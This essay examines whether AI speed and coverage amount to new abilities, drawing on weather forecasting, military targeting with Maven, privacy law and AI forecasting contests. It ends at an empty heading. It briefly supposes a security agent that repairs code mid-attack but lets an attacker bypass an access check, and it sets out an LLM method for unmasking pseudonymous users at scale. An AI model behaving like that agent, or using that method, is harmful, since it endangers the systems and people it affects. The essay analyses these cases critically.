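Some reports matter only in combination. Two clinics in different towns may each report one case of a rare food poisoning, and neither case is alarming until somebody notices the other. To be sure of catching every such link among one hour's 600 reports, the analysts would have to compare every pair, which is 600 × 599/2, or 179,700 comparisons. At a minute each, these would take about 3,000 analyst-hours, and another 600 reports would arrive in the next hour.

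If the arrival rate doubles, the reading doubles but the number of comparisons roughly quadruples, to 719,400. The second clinic may not report until the next day. At the original rate, comparing each hour's reports with those of the previous 24 hours would add 8.64 million comparisons, which would take 144,000 analyst-hours for every hour of reports.

Nobody would work this way. If the analysts sort the reports into 20 districts of 30 reports each and compare only within districts, they have 8,700 comparisons to make, which take 145 hours. But they would miss the link between the two clinics if the clinics were in different districts. They could sort the reports again by subject, for about the same amount of work, and would then miss only pairs that differ in both district and subject. Sorting works well when the analysts know in advance what kind of link they are looking for.

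Filtering saves even more work. If a program discards four-fifths of the reports before anyone compares them, only 120 remain, and these form 7,140 pairs. But a filter that seems good enough for single reports can be noticeably worse at preserving the connections between them. If it keeps 90 percent of the reports that matter, and its mistakes are independent, it keeps both halves of a pair only 81 percent of the time and all three parts of a three-way link only 73 percent of the time.

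Sixty copies of the fifty-times-faster system could make all 179,700 comparisons within the hour, with no sorting or filtering. If they wrongly flagged one pair in a thousand, they would raise about 180 false alarms an hour. Checking these at five minutes each would keep 15 people busy. That is far fewer than 3,000, but they would still need to be good at telling a real link from a coincidence.

### One picture of everything

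A larger team can deal with unrelated reports because each analyst can take the next one without consulting anybody. But the control room's director may need a single map of the flood that shows which roads are open, where the boats are and which hospitals have beds. A report that a bridge has closed changes what she should do about an ambulance in another report. She can't read every report herself, because an hour's worth would take her 100 minutes even at ten seconds each.

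So other people have to summarise the reports for the director. If an analyst takes five minutes to read a report, a team leader takes ten to combine it with others, and a deputy takes another ten to combine the leaders' summaries, the director's map is at least 25 minutes out of date. Extra analysts shorten the queue but don't reduce those 25 minutes, and a big enough team may need another layer of leaders as well as the usual extra coordination work. The staff can process all 600 reports an hour and still send an ambulance to a bridge that closed 20 minutes earlier.

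Each summary also leaves things out, and its writer may not know that another team has related information. Ciocarlie and colleagues think AI agents have an advantage because they can reason over a large amount of material at once, whereas people examine it piece by piece. If the reports average 200 words, an hour's worth comes to about 160,000 tokens, so a model that accepts a million tokens could take in roughly six hours of reports at once. It might still miss the connection between the bridge and the ambulance, but both reports would be in its input.

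### Richardson's forecast

A weather forecast also has to combine data from many places, because the weather over one town depends on the air around it. The English mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson was the first to try to calculate a forecast from the laws of physics. He divided the atmosphere into cells and worked out by hand how the pressure and wind in a cell would change.

Richardson's test used observations from across Europe at 7 a.m. on 20 May 1910. According to American Scientist, he wanted to find the pressure and wind three hours later at two points near the middle of the continent, and he chose a day long past because pencil and paper could not keep pace with the weather. ManUniCast's *UK Weather & Air Quality Forecasting Teaching Portal*, a University of Manchester site, calls it a six-hour forecast. *Working draft of getting the conditions right* quotes Richardson as writing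 that the work, including drawing up the forms for the calculation, took him "the best part of six weeks".

Richardson took six weeks to calculate a six-hour forecast, 168 times as long as the period it covered. If he worked 40 hours a week, he spent 240 hours on his two points, so 40 people who shared the work perfectly could have finished in six hours. A forecast for 270 points would have needed 5,400 people. These figures leave out the time needed to exchange results between neighbours, but they include the time he spent drawing up forms, which he had to do only once. Even with 5,400 people, the forecast would have been ready only at the end of the six hours it covered. Finishing three hours earlier would have taken twice as many people.

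They would also have been wrong. Richardson calculated that the surface pressure would change by 145 hectopascals in six hours, about a seventh of normal air pressure at sea level. Donner, Schubert and Somerville call this "a totally unrealistic value" in *The Development of Atmospheric General Circulation Models*. Other people later found and corrected the technical errors in his method. Before those corrections, a larger team would only have produced the wrong forecast sooner.

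In 1950 Jule Charney, Ragnar Fjørtoft and John von Neumann made four 24-hour forecasts on ENIAC, an early electronic computer. They used a much simplified model, and History of Information's *Jule Charney, Agnar Fjörtoff & John von Neumann Report the First Weather* describes its grid as 270 points about 700 kilometres apart, covering North America. Each forecast took about 24 hours to produce, so the team was "just able to keep pace with the weather," according to the World Meteorological Organization's history *Weather and Climate Forecasting*.

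ENIAC could have produced forecasts for North America without a backlog, but each would have been ready only when the day it described was over, too late to be useful. A second ENIAC could have handled another continent without giving North America any more notice. A machine twice as fast would have given twelve hours' notice. But faster arithmetic alone would not have achieved this, because each forecast used about 25,000 punched cards and handling them took most of the time.

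The ENIAC forecasts were far from perfect, but Lynch writes in *The ENIAC Forecasts* that they were encouraging enough for numerical forecasting to become routine within about five years. According to *The first numerical weather prediction on ENIAC* (2011), Lynch later ran the same forecasts on a mobile phone in less than a second.

The phone did nothing that required AI. A person could have done every step by hand, but would have finished after the weather had already happened. Once the method was sound, faster computation made real forecasts possible, but it cannot extend them indefinitely because weather is chaotic.

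### Eight million imagery analysts

Satellites have created a similar problem for the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the US government. In a June speech, *GEOINT 2017 Symposium* (2017), Robert Cardillo, then NGA's director, estimated that the agency would need eight million analysts to examine by hand all the commercial satellite imagery it expected over the next 20 years. He didn't explain how he arrived at the number. In NGA's *GEOINT 2018 Symposium* (2018), he joked that even with a good budget the agency would be short by "roughly 7.999 million". Federal News Network gives the agency's estimate as six million.

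Planet Labs takes 1.5 million satellite pictures a day, according to Federal News Network. If each picture needs one minute of an analyst's time, looking at them all would take 3,125 analysts working eight hours every day. If each needs an hour, it would take 187,500.

A second estimate comes from *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. In 2022 the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. A year of imagery would therefore take 365 × 85, or about 31,000, years of work, so Maxar would need about 31,000 analysts to keep up with its own satellites. That is far below Cardillo's eight million, but his figure covered a whole industry's future output. Maxar had an interest in making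 its output sound vast. The two figures are evidence that the work exceeds what any plausible staff could do, but they are too rough to show by how much.

Cardillo wanted to automate 75 percent of the analysts' tasks. If all tasks took equally long, that would still leave work for two million people. His best example was a program that traced the coastline of a river delta in under six minutes, which took an analyst five hours. Even if every task became fifty times faster, as this one did, the agency would still need 160,000 analysts. He compared the times but not the errors, so we can't tell from his example whether the new coastline is accurate enough for navigation.

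The estimate also assumes that somebody has to examine every picture. Cardillo told Federal News Network that in his day a person either looked at an image or it went into the library unexamined. Analysts presumably left many of those pictures there because nothing in them seemed important, but they can only judge this from what they already know. Lopez, in *Artificial Intelligence Can Free Imagery Analysts to Focus More on the Unknown*, reports that NGA analysts may spend up to half their time on familiar activity in places where everybody is already looking. A team that puts pictures of places it already considers important first will keep up with those places but may never reach an unfamiliar one.

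### Twenty people instead of two thousand

In *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Probasco (2024) describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps helped develop the Maven Smart System. This software gathers data from many sensors, highlights possible targets in images and carries strike requests up the chain of command. She claims that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using it matched the performance of an American cell in the Iraq war that had more than two thousand staff.

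Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, Pentagon officials and contractors involved with the system and attended one exercise in June 2023. This is good evidence about how the software was developed, but weaker evidence for a hundredfold gain. The corps achieved its result in exercises, which begin with simulations and end with live fire at practice targets, whereas the earlier cell worked in a war. It is also unclear whether the two thousand people did the same jobs as the twenty. Whitworth (2025) repeats the comparison in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, but he then directed NGA, which ran part of the Maven programme.

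Some of the gain probably has little to do with machine judgement. CSIS quotes Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, as saying that analysts used to spend about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. If software had removed all the gathering, each analyst could have done about 33 times as much analysis without thinking any faster. Another official said people had been moving detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Connecting those systems removes that manual work, and a defender of the dedicated-analyst argument can reasonably say that ordinary software could have done much of this.

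Probasco reports that army leaders hoped such units would eventually make a thousand good decisions an hour about whether to choose or dismiss a target. If 20 people split these decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. Whitworth says NGA gets millions of machine detections a day. Even two million a day would be about 23 every second, too many for people to examine each one.

The machine's accuracy therefore matters. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) cites Pentagon data, which Bloomberg published in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent. The system has changed since then, and CSIS says its performance has improved dramatically. But at the accuracy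 reported in 2024, a person with 72 seconds would often have had to correct the machine's suggestion rather than just approve it.

Correctly identifying an object may also not be enough. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes an American raid near the Syrian village of Barisha in 2019. Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the commander called in an attack on it. According to the survivor, the men inside were farm workers on their way home. Two of them were killed, and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim. The software had correctly detected a vehicle, but the commander needed to know who was in it. Shabibi finds no evidence that Maven has made targeting more accurate or reduced harm to civilians.

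### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. With Maven's help, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. CSIS calls this a tenfold increase over what had been possible. That day a missile hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Military Times reports that UN and Iranian officials counted at least 168 dead, including more than 100 children under 12.

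The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval compound. An analyst noticed and recorded the change in 2019, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. But the analyst's tool had no link to the official target database, and nobody updated the entry there.

Military Times reports that former military officials blamed people, not AI, for the US strike on an Iranian school. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* summarises an investigation in which Bloomberg blames overreliance on AI as well as outdated intelligence, cuts to civilian-protection teams and the rush to finalise targets. Much of this reporting relies on anonymous officials.

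On either account, the problem was that nobody had compared the note with the database entry, not that people read too slowly. The information had been available for almost seven years. A system that checked every proposed target against every note might have found the discrepancy. That is a serious argument for machines that can combine large amounts of material, but not for ones that only choose targets faster, which would have reached the same school sooner.

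Sources told CNN that the targeting platform contained repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). A warning is useful only if someone has time to investigate it before the strike, and when targets arrive faster, reviewers have less time for each one unless the number of reviewers grows too.

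By the end of the first month of the Iran war, 13,000 targets had been struck, but the war was still going on almost nine months after it began. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former US official, who thinks leaders have confused speed and scale with victory.

### Watching for attacks on computers

Security teams face a stream of alerts, each of which may have its own deadline. Ciocarlie and colleagues give real-time monitoring and the detection of malicious insiders as examples of defences that take too much human effort and also need a faster response than people can give.

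Hiring more staff lets a company handle more work, but it doesn't shorten the time each task takes. Suppose a company's software raises 10,000 alerts a day and an analyst needs ten minutes to investigate each. The company could keep up with about 210 analysts working eight-hour days. But if a real attack does its damage within 30 seconds, even an analyst who starts at once will finish too late. An agent would have to investigate at least twenty times as fast to finish in time, and faster still if it also had to stop the attack.

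At that speed, nobody can check the agent's decision before it takes effect. If the agent wrongly disconnected a machine after one alert in a thousand, the company would lose ten machines a day to false alarms. That might be tolerable for office laptops but not for equipment in an operating theatre. Ciocarlie and colleagues describe a worse possibility, in which an agent repairs a program during an attack and keeps it running but lets the attacker bypass an access check, when a crash would have been safer.

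A company would therefore have to measure how often an agent's quick answers were right before relying on them. It could start by letting the agent recommend actions while people made the decisions, then compare the recommendations with what investigators later found. During that trial, people would still be too slow to stop the 30-second attack.

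## Is doing an ordinary analysis on every case a new ability?

A competent analyst can investigate any one of a company's 10,000 daily alerts in ten minutes, and an agent that investigates them all may do no better on each one. The dedicated-analyst argument is most convincing for work like this, where a person could easily handle any single alert but not all of them.

Coverage is the share of relevant cases that anybody examines. If there are *M* cases, each takes *h* hours, and a team has *A* working hours before the deadline, the team can cover at most *A*/(*Mh*) of them. Suppose a tax office receives two million returns a year, and an auditor needs four hours to check one. The office's 500 auditors each work 1,600 hours a year, or 800,000 hours in total. They can check 200,000 returns, so coverage is 10 percent.

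Raising coverage is different from doing one hard task quickly. A faster thinker who finishes a calculation in a day instead of a year gets one answer sooner. If the tax office raised its coverage to 100 percent, perhaps by hiring another 4,500 auditors, it would audit 1.8 million people whose returns nobody would otherwise have opened, though no single audit would be quicker or better than before.

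The value of checking every return depends on what the office wants to know. A random sample of 1,000 returns can estimate the share with errors to within about three percentage points, and checking the other 1,999,000 would improve that estimate very little. But if the office wants the name of everyone who underpaid, the sample will miss nearly all of them. Auditors also pick returns that look suspicious. If they pick well, the first 10 percent they check may include most of the missing money, and checking the rest will mainly add people whom nobody suspected.

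### Compiled records in American law

The US Supreme Court has faced versions of this question several times. In 1989 it decided a case about Charles Medico, whom a state crime commission had linked to a business dominated by crime figures. A CBS News correspondent and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press had asked the FBI for his rap sheet, a list of arrests and charges. According to Middle Tennessee State University's *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee For Freedom of the Press*, the correspondent could have found arrest information at local courthouses. The FBI had already collected such records on about 24 million people.

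The Department of Justice's *Reporters Committee Decided Broadly* (1989) reports that the Court ruled unanimously against the journalists. The Court's reasoning introduced the idea of "practical obscurity". Schulz, in *U.S. Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*, explains that details in court records can be so hard to find that a person has a privacy interest in keeping the collection of them from the public. The United States has roughly 3,000 counties, so a reporter who didn't know where to look would need about twelve years to visit every county courthouse at a rate of one per working day, while the FBI could simply print the sheet.

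In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police had attached a GPS device to a suspect's car and tracked it for four weeks. All nine justices agreed that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches, but they split over the reason (Thompson, *United States v. Jones*, 2012). The majority relied on the physical attachment of the device, while Justice Samuel Alito, writing for four justices, relied on the length of the tracking. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, in *The United States Supreme Court Rules that Certain GPS Surveillance Constitutes a Search*, Alito argued that before computers, people's main protection was that long surveillance was difficult and expensive, so society expected that the police "simply could not" secretly record every movement of a car for a very long time.

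Alito's "could not" is literally false of any particular car. Four weeks is 672 hours. If following a car takes five officers at a time, the job takes 3,360 officer-hours, or 21 officers working full time. That is costly, as Alito pointed out, but a police force could do it for one important suspect. For a thousand suspects, it would need 21,000 officers. His claim is therefore most plausible if it is about following many suspects at once.

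In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court extended this protection to a phone company's records of where a customer's phone had been. It extended the protection again in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), which concerned a bank robbery in Virginia. The police had no suspect, so they obtained a warrant requiring Google to hand over data on every phone within 150 metres of the bank around the time of the robbery. Google eventually gave them three names, including Okello Chatrie's. The Court held, by six votes to three, that this was a search. The majority wrote that such data let the police reconstruct people's past movements "with no real effort", for any number of people in any number of places.

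Police had found the method convenient. According to the Supreme Court, Google received its first such warrant in 2016, then received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

*Chatrie* does not prove that scale creates a new ability, because it combines wider coverage with a new kind of record. In an interview with Mother Jones, *SCOTUS just issued its biggest privacy ruling in a decade* (2026), Stevie Glaberson of Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy and Technology says it was not previously possible for the police to retroactively tail all of us. Only the "all of us" part is about coverage. The ability to look back comes from the new record, not from doing more of an old analysis, since no number of officers can follow someone in the past. The Court also rejected the government's argument that two hours of data were too little to matter, and said the Fourth Amendment applies regardless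 of quantity. Of these cases, the one about the rap sheet is the closest to the dedicated-analyst argument, because the facts were already available and only the compilation was new.

*Chatrie* also raised the question of what counts as examining a case. Chatrie's lawyers argued that the warrant was too broad because Google had to go through the data of millions of people to find a handful (Fritze, 2026, *Police must obtain a warrant when seeking sweep of cellphone location data*). Justices replied at the hearing that software, not people, had done the scanning, according to Laperruque (2026) in *SCOTUS's Signals in Chatrie and on the Potential Limits of Location Tracking*. The Court left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid. Checking whether a phone was near a bank takes no judgement, so most of us would probably not feel investigated. That would be harder to say of a system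 that read everybody's letters and formed an opinion of each writer.

### Do public facts stay public?

The opposing view is that a fact anyone may look up stays public, no matter how many other facts are looked up with it. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's dissent in *Chatrie* comes close to this. Bomboy's *Justices say police access to geofence data falls under Fourth Amendment protection* reports her view that Chatrie could not reasonably expect privacy for records of his movements in public, since he had chosen to share them with Google. Alito also dissented, as he had in *Carpenter*, despite his opinion in *Jones*. In *Carpenter v. United States*, Alito (2018) shared the majority's concern about new technology but feared that the majority's reasoning would threaten legitimate investigations.

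This view has considerable merit. If a clerk may lawfully read one court file, it is hard to say how many more she can read before it becomes an intrusion. Justice Alito had the same difficulty in *Jones*, where he declined to say how many days of tracking were too many. It also seems odd that people should have a right to have others work inefficiently.

However, a collection isn't necessarily harmless just because each item in it is. A bridge that can carry any one of forty lorries may not be able to carry all forty at once, even if nobody can say which lorry would be one too many. Privacy may or may not work the same way, but the lack of a sharp line doesn't settle whether a large collection does harm. In the rap-sheet case, the Court evidently thought that a complete record could harm someone in a way that scattered files did not.

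### Putting names to anonymous accounts

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether language models could identify people who write online under pseudonyms from what those people reveal about themselves. Unlike the FBI's files and Google's database, these systems had to interpret what people had written.

So that they could check the results, the researchers chose 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had publicly linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages. They removed the names and links and gave an AI agent a description of each user. The agent correctly identified 226 users (67 percent), named the wrong person for 25, and gave no answer for nearly all the rest. Each attempt cost $1 to $4, or about $1.50 to $6 per correct identification.

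The agent also tried to identify 33 scientists from interviews that Anthropic had published after removing personal details. It seems to have got nine right and two wrong, though the researchers had to judge these matches themselves.

In a larger test, a system had to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. When it answered only at a confidence level where 99 percent of its answers were right, it found 45.1 percent of the matches. An older statistical method found 0.1 percent. This is useful evidence about the version of the dedicated-analyst argument in which people have ordinary software, because the older method needs facts in fixed categories and can extract little from ordinary prose. But when the new system had to link people's posts in one film forum to their posts in others, it found only 2.8 percent of the matches at the same level of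 accuracy.

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who publicly link their accounts are probably easier to identify than people who are trying to hide. They also estimate that the agent does in minutes what could take a dedicated human investigator hours, but they did not test it against investigators.

Their paper contains both readings of scale. They write that language models don't necessarily exceed human capability, because the models use the same clues a skilled investigator would recognise, and that the real change is in cost. Yet they conclude that in many cases the models enable attacks that would not have been possible before.

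Suppose an investigator needs three hours per account and charges $40 an hour. Identifying one person would cost $120, compared with at most $4 for the agent. A company that wants to unmask a single anonymous critic might pay either price. Investigating all 89,000 accounts would take people 267,000 hours, or more than 130 years of full-time work, and cost about $10.7 million. The agent would cost at most $356,000. Hardly anyone would pay $10.7 million to identify the members of a discussion site, but many companies and governments could afford $356,000.

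They would also misidentify about 6,600 of the 89,000 if the agent made mistakes as often as it did with the 338 users. Somebody looking for one person can check the answer before acting on it, but anyone naming all of them probably won't check each name. Naming everyone may therefore harm people whom a human investigator would never have considered.

### A leak and a dental practice

The same kind of coverage can serve better purposes. Suppose a source gives 300 journalists ten million documents from an offshore law firm, and they want to publish in a year. At 1,600 hours each, they have 480,000 hours. Reading every document at three minutes each would take 500,000 hours, so they would not quite finish even if they did nothing else. In practice they would search for politicians' names and, like the newspaper's reporters, miss whatever their search terms left out.

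If the documents average 500 words, they contain about 6.7 billion tokens. At the speed and price of the port of Bun, AI copies could read them all in under two weeks for about $190,000. The journalists would still have to confirm whatever the copies found. If the copies flagged one document in a thousand and each flag took three hours to check, the checking would take 30,000 hours, or a year for 19 journalists, leaving the other 281 free to write or investigate something else. Current tools might therefore make it possible to read every document instead of only some, although the copies could miss names as easily as tired journalists do.

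Security work offers a similar opportunity. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, observes that large organisations can pay skilled defenders to watch their systems around the clock, while smaller ones can't afford large teams or the most talented people. A dental practice, for example, needs only an ordinary security review at a price it can afford. But attackers can use cheap AI labour too, and Lohn finds no single answer to whether AI will favour attack or defence.

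### Any case and every case

In all of these examples, the dedicated-analyst argument goes from the claim that a person could analyse any case you choose to the claim that people could analyse every case. The second claim doesn't follow from the first. A fire station with one engine can send it to any house in town, but not to every house at once. The mistake is easy to miss because both claims are true with unlimited time, but when there is a deadline, the first is often true and the second false.

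So the analysis of a single case is the same ability made cheaper, but the whole system of people, machines and money can still have a new one. I don't think every fall in price creates a new ability. If audits became 10 percent cheaper, the tax office would cover about 11 percent of returns instead of 10, and nobody would call that new. An ability is new only when its likely users can afford a task that was previously beyond any budget they had. Whether it is new therefore depends on the user, because a rich government may have been able to watch a whole town long before a small company could.

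The choice of description matters when somebody has to make a rule. An agency that already lets people read court files one at a time has no reason to hesitate before publishing them all in a searchable form if only single cases count, but publishing them is a separate decision if coverage counts. Similarly, a developer who tests whether a model can identify people that a skilled investigator couldn't may find nothing alarming, but might find much to worry about by testing how many people it can identify for $1,000. Lermen and colleagues doubt that developers can reliably block this kind of misuse, because each part of the work looks harmless by itself.

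The choice matters much less for someone who was always worth a few hours of an investigator's time, such as a well-known dissident, because obscurity never protected her very well. The people with the most to lose from full coverage are those who were protected by obscurity because nobody had a particular reason to look for them.

Some precautions make sense only if the number of cases matters. Lermen and colleagues suggest that websites limit how quickly anyone can download data about their users, a limit that would barely inconvenience someone trying to identify one account. Google went further in July 2025, when it moved its location records from its servers to users' phones. The Supreme Court notes that Google says it can no longer answer warrants for data on everyone near a crime scene. Police can presumably still seek a warrant for a suspect's phone, but only after they have identified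 the suspect.

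## Have speed and scale made AI forecasts better than those of human teams?

AI systems can raise coverage in forecasting much as they can in auditing, because a company that used to pay for one forecast a year can now ask for thousands. They might also make forecasts more accurate or update them sooner. If a shipping company wants to know whether a canal will reopen by June, a better forecaster might give a more accurate probability, answer the same question about 400 other waterways and ports, or revise its answer ten minutes after a government announcement instead of the following Monday. Faster thinking and extra copies of a system produce more answers and quicker revisions almost automatically, but they make a single answer more accurate only if the extra thinking gets more out of the evidence.

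### How an AI forecaster works

Most AI forecasters are ordinary language models inside a program that leads them through a long research process. Scott Alexander tried one from the company FutureSearch for Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. He asked how likely it was that the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. After two minutes the system had read 16 websites and started three subagents, each to research part of the question. After five minutes it answered 7 percent and cited 212 sources, at a cost of $8.

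If the sources averaged 1,000 words, reading them at 238 words a minute would take a person about 15 hours. The system's explanation was that too many things had to go right. More than 200 viruses cause colds, the project had little time to complete clinical trials, people might not bother with a daily nasal spray, and the country doesn't count colds well enough to confirm that they had halved. Even with a 50 percent chance of overcoming each of four such obstacles, the project would have only about a 6 percent chance of overcoming all four.

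A system from another company, Preseen, gave 8.8 percent. A superforecaster, one of the few people with the best forecasting records, said 5 to 10 percent, depending on how she read the wording. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but all three may have made the same mistake, and nobody can check the forecasts before 2040.

Other systems divide the work differently. Cassi AI's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, discards irrelevant or outdated results, and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then reviews their reasoning and gives the final probability. A human team could do all of these steps, so premise 2 of the dedicated-analyst argument seems fairly well supported here.

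### Accuracy on the same questions

The most direct comparison comes from Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events. Between January and April 2026, it put the same 99 questions to ten professional forecasters ("Pros") and to AI systems ("bots"). It then combined the Pros' forecasts into one and did the same for ten of the bots. It chose those bots by their results on other questions, so a bot could not get onto the team by being lucky on the 99.

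The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it with each other. The bots had only the last 90 minutes of those three days and could not see what the Pros had said.

On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is 100 × ln(*b*/*h*), where *b* is the probability that the bots gave to what actually happened and *h* is the probability that the humans gave. If the bots said 60 percent and the Pros said 50 percent, the bots gain 18 points when the event happens. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the averages for all six seasons so far:

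| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about four-fifths as much probability as the Pros did. By summer 2026 the difference was a quarter of 1 percent.

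Neither of the 2026 results is statistically significant. For spring, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from −4.9 to 2.4, so the Pros may have been clearly better or slightly worse. If questions keep varying as much as they did that season, a lead of 1.25 points would have to hold over about 830 questions to be statistically significant.

In spring the Pros did better on 64 percent of the questions, but the bots tended to win by more when they won. The bots were ahead on numeric questions and behind on yes-or-no questions, although Metaculus warns against drawing strong conclusions from such small groups of questions.

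Individual Pros did better than the team result suggests. Nine of the ten beat every bot in spring, and four did so in summer. But the Pros could see each other's forecasts and may have benefited from what the others knew, while each bot worked alone. The team comparison is therefore fairer.

These results partly support the dedicated-analyst argument. A good human team with three days per question still forecasts at least about as well as the best bots. But the team had 48 times as long as the bots, and Metaculus did not test what the Pros would have forecast after 90 minutes.

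In a less direct comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in July 2026, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. Some of the benchmark's questions come from data series, such as share prices, and the rest from prediction markets, where people bet on events. The best system was Cassi's. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41 percent of the time. It was also the first system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions.

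Warren Hatch, in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, objects that the human forecasts are two years old and that today's systems answer entirely different questions. Hatch writes for Good Judgment, which provides forecasts by its own certified Superforecasters, so he has an interest in the outcome. But his objection is a good one, because we can compare the two sets of forecasts only by estimating how much harder one set of questions was. The Forecasting Research Institute accepts that its estimate becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

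Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that some of the market questions need little judgement. One asked whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which climate data can largely answer. Good Judgment also suspects that some systems repeat the market's price, because the forecasts of an older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with market prices. A system that copied the price would look as accurate as the market without having forecast anything.

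Hatch proposes a contest in which AI and human forecasters get the same questions, starting time, information and scoring rules. The Metaculus test comes close, although he points out that its Pros are not Good Judgment's Superforecasters.

AI systems have also entered the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament with about fifty questions. People took the first two places in spring 2026, and Preseen's bot came third. In the summer round, which ended on 5 September, a bot won for the first time, and other bots came second and fifth. Partway through the round, forecasters on Metaculus had given a bot a 15 percent chance of winning. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot alone in less than 150 hours and spent a couple of thousand dollars on computing and data.

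A win against hundreds of entrants is impressive, but luck matters a lot over fifty questions. Only two people and two bots from the spring top ten were also in the top ten partway through the summer. The human entrants are also not necessarily the world's best forecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches.

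The Cup also rewards entrants for being close to the right answer for as long as possible, so it measures quick revision as well as accuracy. The comparison with the Pros uses each side's forecast at a single moment. This may partly explain why a bot could win the Cup in the same summer that the best bots failed to beat the Pros.

### Does more thinking improve a forecast?

De Neufville thinks speed can make a forecast more accurate. He argues that people often rely on judgement because a full analysis would take too long, whereas an AI system can look up how often similar events happened and work through the details. He estimates that a language model does a week of his research in half an hour. In one of his examples, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to research a question.

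If he is right, a forecaster should become more accurate when it does more work and nothing else changes. Metaculus tested this with eight pairs of bots. Both bots in a pair used the same model and instructions, but one was set to reason longer before answering. That bot scored higher in all eight pairs. If the setting made no difference and the pairs were independent, the chance of this would be 1 in 256. But all the pairs answered the same questions, so luck on a few questions could have helped several of the longer-reasoning bots at once.

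The size of the gain varied. These scores measure each bot against the other bots that Metaculus ran:

| Model | Standard reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 4.6 | 11.3 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6.2 | 8.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.5 | 8.6 |

For GPT-5.1, the gain from extra thinking is roughly what a bot would gain by assigning the actual outcome a probability of 53.5 percent instead of 50 percent. This is the best evidence in these tournaments that extra thinking improves individual forecasts. But comparing only two thinking settings can't show where the improvement stops. All of these simple bots also ranked below the best bots in the tournament, so extra thinking may help weak forecasters catch up without making strong ones better.

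The effect of more searching is harder to assess. Metaculus ran eleven bots on one older model, DeepSeek-R1, and gave each a different way to look up information. The best two averaged 3.5 and 3.2 points, which is no real difference. One of those two also beat a bot that did no research, but not by enough to rule out chance. The test was probably too small to show a benefit, since it would be surprising if reading the news didn't help predict events. It also varied only the kind of search, not how many searches a bot made.

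Metaculus also surveyed bot builders and, based on their answers, recommends working on research more than on reasoning. However, none of the 33 features it examined had a statistically significant link to performance after it corrected for multiple comparisons. The decline of Metaculus's own simple bots, which ask a model for a forecast after one search, is better evidence that research programs help. The best of them came second out of 96 in the second quarter of 2025 but 18th out of 173 in spring 2026. However, the more elaborate bots that overtook it also differed in many other ways.

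Adding more bots seems to stop helping quickly. In spring, the best bot scored −4.5 against the Pros on its own, and teams of two to ten bots scored about −2. Teams larger than ten did worse. Wilson reports that in summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, compared with −0.26 for the top ten.

Some simple statistics show why numbers help only up to a point. Suppose all forecasters' errors are equally large on average, and let *r* be the correlation between any two forecasters' errors. If the average squared error of one forecaster is 1, the average squared error of *n* forecasters' combined forecast is

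*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*.

If *r* is 0.6, four forecasters reduce the error from 1 to 0.7, ten reduce it to 0.64, and a million can't reduce it below 0.6. Copies of one model that read the same news probably share a large part of their mistakes, so they would get close to this limit with only a few copies.

The formula predicts that large teams stop improving, but these teams got worse as they grew because Metaculus added the bots in order of skill, starting with the best. Its results therefore don't show what would happen if someone ran the best bot 500 times instead of five. That experiment would be fairly cheap, and it would measure the value of extra copies much more directly.

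### More questions and quicker revisions

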